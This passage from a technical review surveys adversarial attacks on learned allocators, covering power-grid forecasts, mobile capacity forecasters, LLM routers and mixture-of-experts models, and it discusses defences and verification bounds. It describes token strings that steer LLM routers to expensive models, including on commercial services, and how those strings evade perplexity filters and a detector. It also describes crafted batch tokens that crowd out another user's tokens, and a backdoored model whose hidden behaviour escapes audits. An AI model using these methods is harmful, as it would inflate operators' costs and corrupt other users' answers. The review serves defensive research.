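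The harm from a missing answer depends on the fallback. Wong and colleagues note that a car has no single safe default, because the right action depends on the traffic around it. A base station is easier, because it could stay within its power cap by splitting power equally until the next valid answer. The failure can also occur without an attacker. In one version of the speed planner, only 12.8 per cent of the training runs without a defence succeeded.

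### Repairing the matrix

The defence in *Beyond NaN* splits A into its singular values and the directions they apply to, raises any singular value that is too small, and puts the matrix back together:

σᵢ′ = max(σᵢ, σmax / B)

The new matrix A′ has a condition number of at most B, which the designer chooses. The paper's algorithm has "min" where this formula has "max", but the paper's text describes raising the small values. Using "min" would shrink the large values and leave any zero unchanged, so a singular matrix would stay singular.

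Wong and colleagues tested B = 2, 10, 100 and 200, and none of their attacks produced NaN at any of them. The defence didn't reduce accuracy on the Sudoku task, where the share of correct cells was 91 per cent without it and 93 to 96 per cent with it. On the bins task with 50 equations, it increased the test error at three of the four values of B. On the same task, they also tried capping only the largest singular value, an idea from defences against ordinary adversarial examples, but zeroing a row or column still produced a successful attack on every model.

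But getting an answer is not the same as getting a feasible allocation. The solver now satisfies A′x = b, and the original equations may not hold. Suppose an attacker has zeroed the second row in the generator example and the designer chose B = 100. The repair changes that row to (0.01, −0.01), so the second equation becomes

0.01 × (x₁ − x₂) = 20

The gap between the generators now has to be 2,000 megawatts, so the solver returns 1,050 and −950. It could also return them in the opposite order, because a row of zeros doesn't determine the sign of the repaired row. The total is still 100, but the gap should have been 20. With B = 2, the repaired row is (0.5, −0.5) and the solver returns 70 and 30, or the reverse, which is wrong but much less absurd. But a small B also alters matrices that were never under attack.

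The paper proves a bound on the error. If x* solves the original equations and x′ solves the repaired ones, then for some such x*

‖x* − x′‖ / ‖x′‖ ≤ κ(A) / B

This bound can't certify that an allocation is safe. The defence changes the matrix only when κ(A) is greater than B, so whenever it does, the right-hand side is above 1 and allows an error larger than the allocation. For a singular matrix the bound is infinite. The bound can still serve as a warning. Wong and colleagues suggest passing the estimate to later parts of the system, which can then accept or reject the answer.

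A more direct bound on the violation follows from another of their results, that the repair changes the matrix by at most σmax / B. Since A′x′ = b, the allocation misses the original equations by (A − A′)x′, and therefore

‖Ax′ − b‖ ≤ (σmax / B) × ‖x′‖

In the example with B = 100, the bound is 0.01414 × 1,416 ≈ 20, and the actual miss is 20. The system could also skip the bound and compare Ax′ with b directly. However, both checks use the matrix that the attacked network produced, so they measure a miss of 20 against the false equation 0 = 20, while the allocation misses the true rule about the gap by 1,980.

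### Wrong answers without a warning

If the generator problem also requires both outputs to be non-negative, the repaired equations with B = 100 again have no solution. Wong and colleagues found that qpth, the solver library they used, returned an answer without warning when the limits contradicted each other, whereas CVXPY reported that the same problem was infeasible. In one version of the speed planner, 38.6 per cent of qpth's outputs broke the limits, even though the problem explicitly required the speed to be non-negative. A standard equation-solving routine in PyTorch and TensorFlow likewise gave badly wrong results for singular matrices. These tests used PyTorch 1.8.1 and TensorFlow 2.5.0, and later versions may behave differently.

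An attacker can create contradictory limits. Suppose a firm has to finish 120 jobs with at most 100 servers, and a network estimates that each server finishes 1.5 jobs. The firm needs at least 80 servers, so any number from 80 to 100 works. If false input lowers the estimate to one job per server, the firm appears to need 120 servers, and the solver finds no feasible number.

The appendix to *Beyond NaN* describes a general attack of this kind, based on Farkas' lemma, which states that a set of linear limits has no solution exactly when some sum of them, each multiplied by a non-negative weight, is a contradiction. Here the limits "servers ≤ 100" and "120 ≤ servers" add up to 120 ≤ 100. The attack measures how far the limits are from such a contradiction and uses gradient descent to bring that distance to zero. Wong and colleagues demonstrated it on a problem with a two-by-two matrix, and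 found that it was slow and sometimes numerically unstable on larger ones. Controlling the condition number doesn't prevent this attack, because limits can contradict each other without any matrix being close to singular.

A solver that reports the contradiction at least alerts the operator. The attacker can avoid the alert by raising the estimate instead. If the estimate is two jobs per server, the solver rents 60 servers and reports success, but those servers finish only 90 of the 120 jobs.

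### Plans that fit the wrong forecast

The same thing happens when a forecast goes to a separate planner. If an attacker lowers a demand forecast from 80 units to 60, an exact planner reserves 60, leaving customers 20 short when they try to draw 80.

Planners usually hold some reserve above the forecast. If the attacker can lower the forecast by a fraction q, a reserve of a fraction r covers the true demand only if (1 − q)(1 + r) ≥ 1, which means

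r ≥ q / (1 − q)

In this example q is 0.25, so the planner needs a reserve of 33 per cent of the forecast.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) traced this failure in a simplified model of the Swiss grid. A neural network forecasts the next day's demand from past demand, the calendar and temperature forecasts. One solver uses the demand forecast to decide which of seven generators to switch on, with a reserve of 3 per cent. The next day, a second solver sets the output of those generators to meet the true demand. The attacker can change each temperature by up to 4 degrees Fahrenheit (2.2 degrees Celsius) and doesn't know the forecasting network's parameters. In one version of the attack, they train a substitute network on the same historical data, and in the other they estimate the gradient by querying the real network.

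The changed temperatures raised the average forecast error from about 1.5 per cent to between 9 and 13 per cent. When the attacker aimed to lower the forecasts, some fell by more than 1,000 megawatts. Over ten weeks of simulated operation, the grid had to cut off some customers on 27 per cent of days when the attack used the substitute network and 31 per cent when it used queries. The running generators couldn't raise their output as fast as demand rose on 90 per cent of days with the substitute network and 86 per cent with queries. The paper gives no matching figures for unaltered forecasts, so some of these problems, especially the generators' failure to keep up with demand, might have happened without the attack.

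Both solvers worked correctly, and the second had the true demand, but by then it was too late to switch on more generators. The grid had enough of them, with 11,900 megawatts of capacity for a demand that normally stays below 9,500. If true demand is 9,000 megawatts and the forecast is 8,000, a 3 per cent reserve covers only 8,240, and the formula above gives a required reserve of 12.5 per cent. Generators come in large units, so the ones switched on often have more capacity than the plan requires. This may be why customers lost power on fewer than a third of days despite such large errors.

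*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) adds the limits of individual power lines and lets the attacker falsify only some of the local forecasts. The attacker tries to maximize the cost of the next day's operation. This is a quality attack, although it can also use up reserves.

### A restoration plan with almost no room

*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates a grid restarting after a blackout, when it has little spare capacity. The grid is a local network with 123 connection points, split into four microgrids that each restart in stages. A solver plans the stages using demand forecasts from a neural network, which reads 72 hours of past demand and weather. The attacker changes only the few weather entries with the largest gradients.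 A second solver then tests whether each stage of the plan works at the true demand.

One of the four microgrids restarted despite the attack. The other three failed after it changed eight, six and four weather entries, which left 1, 22 and 81 per cent of their demand unmet, respectively. A standard projected gradient attack that changed 72 entries made only two of the four fail, so the choice of entries mattered more than their number.

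The false forecasts changed how much power the plan scheduled, but not the order in which it reconnected customers. In the worst-hit microgrid, the plan scheduled 2,822 kilowatts for the second stage, and the true demand was 2,844. The plan fixes the output of most power sources in advance, so a few flexible ones have to cover any difference. In the first stage, they covered a gap of 21 kilowatts because they could move anywhere within their rated range. From the second stage on, a limit applies to how fast they can change their output, and the 22-kilowatt gap was too large for them to cover.

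That gap is only 0.8 per cent of demand, so it probably doesn't take an attacker to cause it. The Swiss networks were off by about 1.5 per cent on average without any attack. Chao and colleagues assume that the forecasts are accurate when nobody attacks them, and they don't report how the plan copes with ordinary forecast errors or random changes to the weather data. Their result is strong evidence that the plan has too little reserve, but weaker evidence that inputs chosen by an attacker are dangerous. They recommend planning for a range of possible demands and letting the fixed sources carry more of the load in the early stages, so that the flexible ones keep some capacity free.

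### Misleading a forecast with real traffic

An attacker doesn't always need to falsify data. In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil studied networks that predict how much capacity a mobile cell will need in the next interval, so that the operator can reserve it. Each prediction uses the last six traffic measurements. The attacker controls some phones in the cell and can make them send extra data or none at all. The operator's measurements are still correct, so checking them for tampering would find nothing, but they are poor predictors of traffic in the next interval.

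The attacker can't change past measurements and doesn't know future demand. At each step, they predict the next interval's traffic and query the forecaster with the current traffic unchanged, with a fixed amount added, and with the same amount removed. They then choose the option they expect to cost the operator most under the cost function used to train the forecaster. This function assigns a large penalty when demand exceeds the reserved capacity, which breaches the service agreement, and a smaller one for each unit of unused reserved capacity.

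Changes of up to 10 per cent of peak traffic raised breaches from 2.9 to 10.5 per cent of intervals in 25 cells in Milan. They raised breaches from 2.3 to 4.4 per cent in 30 cells from another dataset, published by the International Telecommunication Union.

The attack moved the forecasts by similar amounts in both places, 21 per cent on average in Milan and 17 per cent in the other cells. The number of breaches differed mainly because more of the Milan forecasts had been only just above the true demand, so a modest decrease took them below it. Forecasts that were well above demand usually moved even higher, because the attacker could raise the operator's cost more easily by wasting capacity than by causing a breach. An attacker who only wanted breaches might cause more of them by setting the cost function accordingly.

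Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's traffic predictor by adding random noise to the true future traffic, and the breach rates above come from the more accurate of two noise levels. They describe this simulation as an upper limit for a given level of accuracy, because random noise averages out while a real predictor could be wrong in the same direction for hours. Changing a cell's traffic by a tenth of its peak would also take a good deal of equipment. The effect fades quickly once the attacker stops, because the altered measurements no longer count after six intervals (an hour in Milan).

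### When the false number affects only the cost

A false forecast can't break a limit if the planner uses it only to compare costs. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) simulates a factory that shifts its production to the hours when electricity is cheap. A network forecasts the next day's hourly prices, and a solver chooses how much power to use each hour to minimise the bill. The limits cover the factory's power range, its storage tank, how fast it can change its output, and the day's total production. None of these limits depends on the price, so every schedule the solver returns meets them, however wrong the forecast is.

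The attack therefore raises the factory's bill. Without an attack, flexible scheduling saved between 3.2 and 8.3 per cent compared with running at a constant rate, depending on the factory's spare production capacity. The factory kept about 90 per cent of this saving when the attacker changed the network's inputs by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, which the researchers consider the most that a person would overlook. With changes five times as large, the more harmful of two attacks wiped out the saving for the factories with the most spare capacity.

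That attack pushed the forecast towards a mirror image of the day's prices, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The other attack simply made the forecast as wrong as possible. It caused errors two to three times as large but did much less damage, because it tended to raise or lower all 24 prices together. If every price P_t rises by the same amount k, the bill becomes

Σ(P_t + k) · p_t = ΣP_t · p_t + k · Σp_t

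The day's total power use, Σp_t, is fixed in this model, so the last term is the same for every schedule and doesn't change which one is cheapest. Forecast error is therefore a poor measure of the harm an attack does to the plan.

The factory's protection depends on how the operator wrote the problem. If its limits included a maximum daily electricity bill, that limit would depend on the price, and an attacker who made expensive hours look cheap could push the true bill over the maximum. The solver would still have correctly found the schedule to be within the limit at the prices it was given.

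## Can spending and capacity limits in computing services be attacked?

A company that answers customers' questions with large language models can save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. A program called a router, usually a trained network, makes this choice, which makes it a learned allocator of the company's budget. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5 includes a router. Customers write the router's input, so an attacker only has to add text to a question, rather than fake a satellite signal or break into a sensor.

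### A spending target that depends on one threshold

A typical router gives each question x a difficulty score, S(x), and sends it to the expensive model if S(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold, and to the cheap model otherwise. To set τ, the operator scores a sample of typical questions and picks the value that gives the intended split. To send 20 per cent of questions to the expensive model, for example, the operator sets τ to the 200th-highest score in a sample of 1,000.

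The router then routes each question separately, without tracking how many it has sent to the expensive model. The target therefore holds only on average, and only if later questions resemble the sample.

A spending limit can fail without an attacker. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) set four open-source routers to send half of all questions to the expensive model. With thresholds based on a large collection of chat questions, about 98 per cent of multiple-choice and school maths questions went to the expensive model. The researchers then calibrated each router separately for those two sets. Even on 72 chat-style test questions, the four routers sent between 57 and 81 per cent to the expensive model instead of 50.

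To see what a missed target costs, suppose each question costs 1 cent on the cheap model and 10 cents on the expensive one, and customers ask 100,000 questions a month.

| Share sent to the expensive model | Cheap model | Expensive model | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (planned) | $800 | $2,000 | $2,800 |
| 60% (under attack) | $400 | $6,000 | $6,400 |
| 100% (worst case) | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

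Pushing the share from 20 to 60 per cent raises the company's bill by $3,600, to 129 per cent more than it planned. The bill grows by a factor of only 2.3 when the share triples, because the company also pays for the cheap answers.

An attacker needs a lot of traffic to do this. Suppose the expensive model receives every altered question and 20 per cent of the others. If the attacker alters a share a of all questions, the expensive model's share is a + 0.2(1 − a), which reaches 0.6 only when a is 0.5. A customer who writes 1 per cent of the questions and alters all of them adds only $72 to the bill.

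Such a customer may have another motive, which Shafran and colleagues call arbitrage. The company can charge less per question than the expensive model costs because it expects to answer most questions cheaply. A customer who always gets the expensive model pays the low price for its better answers, and the company covers the rest of the cost.

### Text that raises the score

Shafran and colleagues raised the score by putting a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) in front of the question. To find the string, they repeatedly picked a position in it, tried 32 random replacements for the token there, and kept whichever version scored highest. The search took about half an hour for the slowest router. They ran it with no question attached, so the same string could go in front of any question, much like the fixed list of shifts that Millán Santos and colleagues computed for phones.

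Telling the router to treat the question as complex didn't work well. These routers are classifiers that score a text and don't follow instructions in it.

The next table shows the share of questions the router sent to the expensive model before and after an attack by an attacker who knew its parameters. Each result is an average over ten strings.

| How the router scores a question | Chat | Multiple choice | School maths |
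|---|---|---|---|
| Compares it with past questions | 81% → 100% | 43% → 94% | 52% → 99% |
| Learned score for each model and question | 58% → 100% | 53% → 90% | 54% → 100% |
| Small text classifier | 67% → 100% | 47% → 100% | 56% → 100% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 57% → 88% | 53% → 98% | 53% → 97% |

The string moved no question from the expensive model to the cheap one, so an attacker can add it to every question without guessing which ones need it. Strings made for one router also worked on others, though less reliably. Across the 12 pairings, they diverted to the expensive model between 16 and 82 per cent of the multiple-choice questions that would have gone to the cheap one.

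The share of correct answers rose from 44–50 per cent to 63–67 per cent on the maths questions, where the expensive model was clearly better, and barely changed on the other two sets, where the models were about equally good. This result resembles the maximum-reward attack of Liu and colleagues, in which better performance hides a broken limit.

Zhang and colleagues attacked the same four routers, this time set to choose between a different pair of models. On maths questions, an attacker who could see the router's scores diverted 86 to 99 per cent of the questions meant for the cheap model to the expensive one. Pushing questions towards the cheap model was harder, with success rates of 10 to 95 per cent. Against the router built on a language model, some strings intended to do this sent more questions to the expensive model instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strange text makes any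 question look more complex. If so, accidental noise in the questions would also tend to raise costs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a readable preface, a method from *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2025). The attacker collects questions that several routers classify as hard, asks a language model to summarise what they have in common, and puts the summary in front of an easy question. This diverted 41 to 90 per cent of the maths questions that the routers would otherwise have sent to a cheaper model. Zhang and colleagues describe the attacker as knowing nothing about the target, but they used the four target routers to pick the hard questions, so the rates may be too high for a router that the attacker has never seen.

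Some systems use a cascade instead of a router. A cheap model answers first, and the system passes the question to a more expensive model only if that answer looks inadequate. An attacker would try to make the cheap model's answer look inadequate. Attacks that only cause delays are a different problem, because they don't change which model answers. Some make a model compute for longer, while the attack in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) targets the software that serves the model.

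### Commercial routers

In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried their 40 strings on three commercial services, using the 72 chat questions. They had no access to the services' routing models.

Unify let users weigh quality against cost, and the test used weights that sent 49 per cent of the questions to the expensive model. The adversarial strings diverted 79 to 91 per cent of the remaining questions to that model, raising the cost of the test from 13 cents to between 21 and 23 cents, about 1.7 times the original cost.

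OpenRouter normally sent 96 per cent of the questions to a cheap model. Nine of the 40 strings moved every question to GPT-4o and raised the cost from 3 cents to 25. The other strings had no effect. The researchers couldn't explain the difference because OpenRouter hadn't documented how it chose a model. An attacker who could see which model answered would only need to try a few strings to find one that worked.

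NotDiamond already sent 82 per cent of the questions to the expensive model. The strings diverted 15 to 21 per cent of the remainder to it, but also moved 1 to 3 per cent of questions the other way. If each rate is a share of its own group, the expensive model's total share rose by at most 3 percentage points. Shafran and colleagues still call the attack effective, but it would hardly change the bill, mainly because NotDiamond was saving little money to begin with.

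None of these attacks broke a hard limit, because none of the tests included one. On the open-source routers and Unify, the attack made the routers miss an average target that the researchers had set. On OpenRouter, where they had set no target, the attack only raised the cost. The services may have changed their routers since the tests.

### Filters for suspicious questions

Because the random strings look odd, a service can try to detect them by measuring each question's perplexity, which is how surprising the text is to a language model. In one test on maths questions, Shafran and colleagues flagged every question with a perplexity above 55, which caught 97 per cent of the altered questions and 3 per cent of the normal ones. When they changed the search to also keep the string's perplexity close to that of normal text, the same filter caught none of the altered questions. The new strings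 diverted 51 to 100 per cent of the questions that would otherwise have gone to the cheaper model, compared with 73 to 100 per cent before.

Zhang and colleagues found that a perplexity filter missed the readable prefaces altogether. PromptGuard, an existing detector of malicious prompts, flagged nearly every question, including harmless ones, and Llama Guard, which screens for unsafe content, did no better than chance. A majority vote among the four routers didn't help, because a string that raises the score on one often raises it on the others.

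They therefore trained their own detector, RerouteGuard. It compares each new question with four normal ones, classifies each pair as the same kind or different, and takes a vote. It caught almost every altered question in the tests, but the test strings came from the same three methods as the training strings, so this doesn't show that it would catch a new method. It also wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of genuinely hard questions, the kind the company pays for the expensive model to answer.

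An attacker who knew the parameters of both the router and the detector searched for strings that got past both, and succeeded in 26 to 32 per cent of cases. A second attacker, who could see only the scores, never succeeded. But the second attacker's search scored each string without a question attached, while the detector judges the string and question together. A better search might succeed, so this failure is weak evidence of safety.

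*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends choosing the model based on information the application controls, such as the task type or the customer's account tier, instead of the customer's text. This prevents attackers from using their text to influence the choice, but the router can then no longer distinguish easy questions from hard ones within the same task.

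Shafran and colleagues also suggest watching for customers whose questions go to the expensive model unusually often, and giving each customer a separate threshold. But some honest customers ask harder questions, and the router can't assess new customers until they have asked enough questions. An attacker could exploit this delay by opening a new account for every question.

A simple counter would protect the budget better. In the earlier example, the company could stop using the expensive model for the month after 20,000 questions, and no text could make it overspend. But the attack would then harm other customers. If the attacker alters half of the 100,000 questions, there are 60,000 questions for those 20,000 places: 50,000 from the attacker and 10,000 hard ones from honest customers. If the company serves them in order of arrival and they are evenly mixed, only about 3,300 of the honest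 customers' hard questions reach the expensive model.

### Crowding out another user's tokens

The same kind of displacement can happen inside a single language model. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a small gating network scores the experts and picks the few with the highest scores. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, has eight experts in each layer and sends each token to two of them, so it uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token.

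If too many tokens prefer the same expert, the others sit idle while it works through the queue. Some designs therefore give each expert a fixed number of places:

places per expert = C × k × N / n

N is the number of tokens in the batch (the group of inputs the model processes together), k is the number of experts per token, n is the number of experts, and C is a slack factor. With 96 tokens, two experts per token and eight experts, C = 1 gives each expert 24 places, which is enough only if the tokens are spread evenly across the experts. If a token's expert is full, the token usually passes to the next layer without that expert's contribution.

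A service may put several users' inputs in the same batch to make better use of its hardware. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed how one user could exploit this. In the simplest design, each expert fills its places in the order that tokens appear in the batch. Suppose two users each send two tokens, the model ranks the same expert first for all four, and that expert has two places. The first user's tokens take both, leaving none for the second user's.

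To test this on Mixtral, Hayes and colleagues made a batch of eight inputs with 12 tokens each. The attacker wrote the first seven, and the last was the victim's question, "1+1=". Each expert could process up to 38 tokens. One expert was full at the start, with 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's. The attacker replaced tokens at random and kept the changes that made the right answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places, the expert did not process the victim's token, and the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

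The expert never processed more than 38 tokens, so the attack did not break the capacity limit. It succeeded because the expert had no spare places. When the researchers raised the number of places to at least 48, half the tokens in the batch, the attack failed.

The experiment favoured the attacker in several ways. Mixtral doesn't normally limit its experts' places, so the researchers added a limit. The attacker also controlled the order of the batch, wrote everything in it except one question, and could see the probability the model gave each possible answer. Even without an attack, the model gave the right answer a probability of only 26 per cent, so a small shift could change its answer. Hayes and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and say it is unclear whether the attack threatens real services. Shuffling the batch stopped their version of the attack.

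Whether current models allow such displacement depends on their design. In the standard version of Mixtral, experts have no fixed capacity, so one user can't take another's place. But *Capacity Overflow* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models for images typically enforce a fixed capacity and let surplus tokens skip the expert. The paper studies a different attacker, who supplies a model with a hidden malicious behaviour. One expert suppresses that behaviour until the expert receives more tokens than it can handle. The paper also notes that auditors choose the batch size for convenience, so their tests may never fill an expert. Tests for displacement between users could miss it for the same reason.

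### Overloading network links

Links between data centres also have fixed capacities, but a traffic engineering system, which divides traffic among them, can't always enforce those limits. It decides what share of each flow takes each path, so the load on a link depends on how much traffic arrives. DOTE, the learned system in *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (2023), chooses the shares using past traffic. It can aim to minimise the maximum link utilisation, which is the traffic on the busiest link divided by that link's capacity. If this ratio exceeds 1, the link is overloaded and has to delay or drop some of the traffic.

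In a simple example, two links each have a capacity of 100 units. Flow X can use both, while flow Y can use only the second. When X is 100 and Y is 20, the best choice is to send 60 units of X over the first link and 40 over the second, so both links carry 60. If an attacker who controls the senders of Y raises it to 90 after the system has fixed these shares, the second link has to carry 130 units, a utilisation of 1.3. Had the system known that Y would be 90, it would have sent 95 units of X over the first link, and both links would have carried 95. The overload is therefore avoidable, and the maximum utilisation is 1.37 times the best possible value. If the attacker raised Y to 110, the second link would be overloaded however the system divided X, so the overload wouldn't be evidence of a flaw in the learned allocator.

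There is some evidence that unusual traffic hurts DOTE. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (2025) compares it with a rival system that doesn't rely on past traffic. DOTE kept link utilisation about as low as the rival did on randomly chosen later traffic, but it did worse on the 100 later traffic patterns that differed most from its training data. The rival's designers ran the comparison, and they trained a separate DOTE model for each part of a divided network. The traffic patterns also occurred naturally. An attacker would look for patterns that cause the greatest overload, which need not be the ones furthest from the training data, so this test doesn't show how much damage an attack could do.

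Comparing utilisation with the best possible value also doesn't show whether a link is overloaded. A utilisation of 0.3 where 0.2 was possible gives a ratio of 1.5, which is higher than the 1.37 in the example, but the link still has 70% of its capacity free.

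## How is the size of the worst violation measured or proved?

An allocator that breaks a limit more often than another can still break it by less. Suppose a tester attacks two allocators with the same 500-milliwatt cap, using 100 inputs for each. Allocator A breaks the cap in 90 cases, always by 2 milliwatts, while allocator B breaks it in 10 cases, always by 100 milliwatts.

| Measure | Allocator A | Allocator B |
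|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 90% | 10% |
| Average violation, all 100 inputs | 1.8 mW | 10 mW |
| Average violation, infeasible cases only | 2 mW | 100 mW |
| Largest violation | 2 mW | 100 mW |

The harm depends on the equipment. If the amplifier tolerates an overload of 5 milliwatts, A does no damage and B may do damage in 10 cases. But if a controller rejects every infeasible allocation and the phones lose service until the next allocation, A causes 90 interruptions and B causes 10. A test report therefore needs to state the rate and size of the violations and what the system does with an infeasible allocation. For a limit on a running total, it also needs to state the length of each run, because an attack that ends a run early can lower the total.

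An average can hide a few very large violations. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) gives the median, the 95th percentile and the maximum for several networks that choose generator settings. One limit concerns reactive power, which supports the grid's voltages but delivers no net energy. For one network, the median violation of this limit was 0.033 per unit, the 95th percentile was 0.138 and the maximum was 0.418, about 13 times the median. (Per unit is a scale on which 1 stands for a reference amount, usually 100 megawatts for power.)

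Some violations may be impossible to measure. *GridSFM* (2026) feeds a network's generator settings into a calculation of the whole grid's state, then measures how far each generator or line exceeds its limit as a percentage of its capability. For some networks, the calculation finds no solution in some cases, and the violation figures leave those cases out. If the omitted cases include the worst settings, the figures are too low. A tester can avoid misleading readers by reporting the number of unsolved cases next to the violations.

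### What a fair test needs

Earlier experiments show how easily a test can mislead, and they suggest six requirements:

- Count clean violations separately. The tester first runs the allocator on unaltered inputs. If 500 randomly chosen cases produce no violation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, because (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This calculation doesn't apply if the tester picked cases that were already feasible, as Manoj and colleagues probably did.
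- Try random changes of equal size, as Manoj and colleagues did.
- Start the attack from several points. If one random start has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a violation, ten independent starts have a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.
- Adapt the attack to the defence. If a controller rescales the network's output, the attacker should search for inputs that cause harm after the rescaling.
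- Check limits at the true state, not the reported one.
- Prove that a feasible allocation existed. An exact solver can check this at the true state.

The tester can skip the true-state check and the feasibility proof for the base station's fixed cap, because it is the same in every state and zero power always satisfies it. Both steps matter for a power grid. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) proposes a quick way to find grid cases in which every setting either breaks a limit or does more economic harm than good. A tester could use such a method to discard these cases before attributing violations to the allocator.

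### Why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety

An attack can fail because the limit cannot be broken or because the search went wrong. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways a gradient attack can go wrong, with a check for each. The experiments use classifiers, but the same faults can affect attacks on allocators.

| Fault | Check | Example with an allocator |
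|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or unavailable | Its length is zero, or computing it gives an error | The attack maximises max(0, total − 500) from a feasible start |
| The gradient is mostly noise | Tiny random shifts change the attacker's objective by 10% or more | The allocator adds random variation to its outputs |
| The software returns the wrong result | The search finds a success but ends on a failure | The total is 505 at step 20 and 498 at step 40 |
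| The search stops too early | The last 10 steps still bring more than 1% of the total improvement | The total is still rising at the last step |
| The attack targets the wrong model | It works on a substitute but not on the target | The attacker ignores a controller that rescales the output |
| The search is stuck | It fails even with no bound on the input change | Every output is pinned at its maximum, so the gradient shows no way forward |

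Pintor and colleagues repeated the evaluations of seven published defences after correcting such faults. In the original tests, the defended models classified between 32 and 95 per cent of the attacked images correctly. After the corrections, they classified between 0 and 9 per cent correctly. One defence's accuracy fell from 48 per cent to 0 when the attack took 100 steps instead of 10. Another defence compressed each image before classifying it, but the original test attacked the classifier without the compression. An attack that took the compression into account reduced accuracy from 74 per cent to 1.

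Four popular attack libraries had a fault that made them return the last input of a projected gradient descent search, even if an earlier one had succeeded. Testers can easily avoid this with an allocator by comparing the allocation with the limits at every step and keeping the input that causes the largest violation.

The check for a stuck search is less conclusive for allocators than for image classifiers. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always turn it into an image of something else, so if the attack fails, the search is at fault. An allocator may have no violating input at all. For example, the satellite's formula keeps its total power within 250 watts, so even an unlimited attack should fail. Pintor and colleagues also warn that passing all six checks doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

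### Lower and upper bounds

Every violation that a tester finds is a lower bound on the worst one, because a bigger one may exist. Verification, which uses mathematics to cover every input in a set at once, gives an upper bound:

largest violation found ≤ worst violation ≤ proved bound

If an attack makes the system exceed its power cap by 5 milliwatts, and a proof rules out any violation above 12, the worst violation is between 5 and 12 milliwatts. A proved bound of zero means no input in the set can break the limit. A large bound may only mean that the proof method is crude, so it isn't evidence of a large violation.

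Tests on typical inputs can give a lower bound far below the size of the worst violation. The grid network that Parker attacked had an average squared error of 0.0003 on its training data and 0.7 on the inputs his searches found, which is more than 2,000 times as large.

### Turning a neuron into linear constraints

Many allocators are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). If a unit receives a, its output is z = max(0, a). Suppose a always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Four inequalities then describe the unit exactly, with the help of a variable b that must be 0 or 1:

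z ≥ 0
z ≥ a
z ≤ u · b
z ≤ a − l · (1 − b)

When b is 0, the inequality z ≤ u · b becomes z ≤ 0, so z must be 0. When b is 1, the inequality z ≤ a − l · (1 − b) becomes z ≤ a, so z must equal a.

The rest of such a network is weighted sums, which are already linear. If the limits are linear too, finding the worst violation becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem where all the formulas are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers routinely handle these programs.

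Take an allocator with one input x between −1 and 1, one ReLU that receives x, and a cap of 10 units. Its total allocation is

total = 10.1 − z + 0.6x, where z = max(0, x)

A tester who tries x = −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 gets totals of 9.5, 9.8, 9.9 and 9.7, and finds no violation. The program for the worst violation, with l = −1 and u = 1, is

maximise 0.1 − z + 0.6x
subject to z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ b, z ≤ x + 1 − b, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and b = 0 or 1

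If b = 0, then z = 0 and x can't be positive, so the violation is 0.1 + 0.6x, which is largest at x = 0. If b = 1, then z = x and x can't be negative, so the violation is 0.1 − 0.4x, which is also largest at x = 0. The worst violation is therefore exactly 0.1, at x = 0, which the tester missed.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of b values, too many for a solver to try them all, so it uses branch and bound. It picks one ReLU, splits the problem into a part with b = 0 and a part with b = 1, and quickly computes an upper bound on the violation in each. If a part's upper bound is below the worst violation found so far, the solver discards that part. Otherwise it splits the part again. A solver that runs out of time still has a valid upper bound, though it may be well above the true worst case.

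### Faster bounds that are less exact

Bound propagation avoids most of this search by passing ranges through the network layer by layer. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, tracks only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. In the example, z is between 0 and 1 and 0.6x is at most 0.6, so the violation is at most 0.1 − 0 + 0.6 = 0.7, seven times the true value. The bound is too high because it combines z = 0 with x = 1, which can't occur together.

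A method called CROWN keeps track of how each quantity depends on the input. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. In the example, only the line below matters. Since max(0, x) ≥ s · x for any slope s between 0 and 1, the violation is at most

0.1 + (0.6 − s) · x

With s = 0 this gives 0.7 again, and with s = 1 it gives 0.5. With s = 0.6 the x cancels and the bound is 0.1, which is exact. CROWN picks its slopes by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN adjusts them to improve the bound. β-CROWN also splits units into active and inactive cases, as a mixed-integer solver does.

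Tuning one slope is enough here because there is only one unit. In a large network, an error in one layer's range widens the ranges in the next, so the bounds can grow quickly with depth. Splitting reduces the errors but takes time.

### Worst cases in power grids

Most of the proofs about allocators concern optimal power flow, the problem of choosing generator outputs at the lowest cost within the grid's limits:

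minimise c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ

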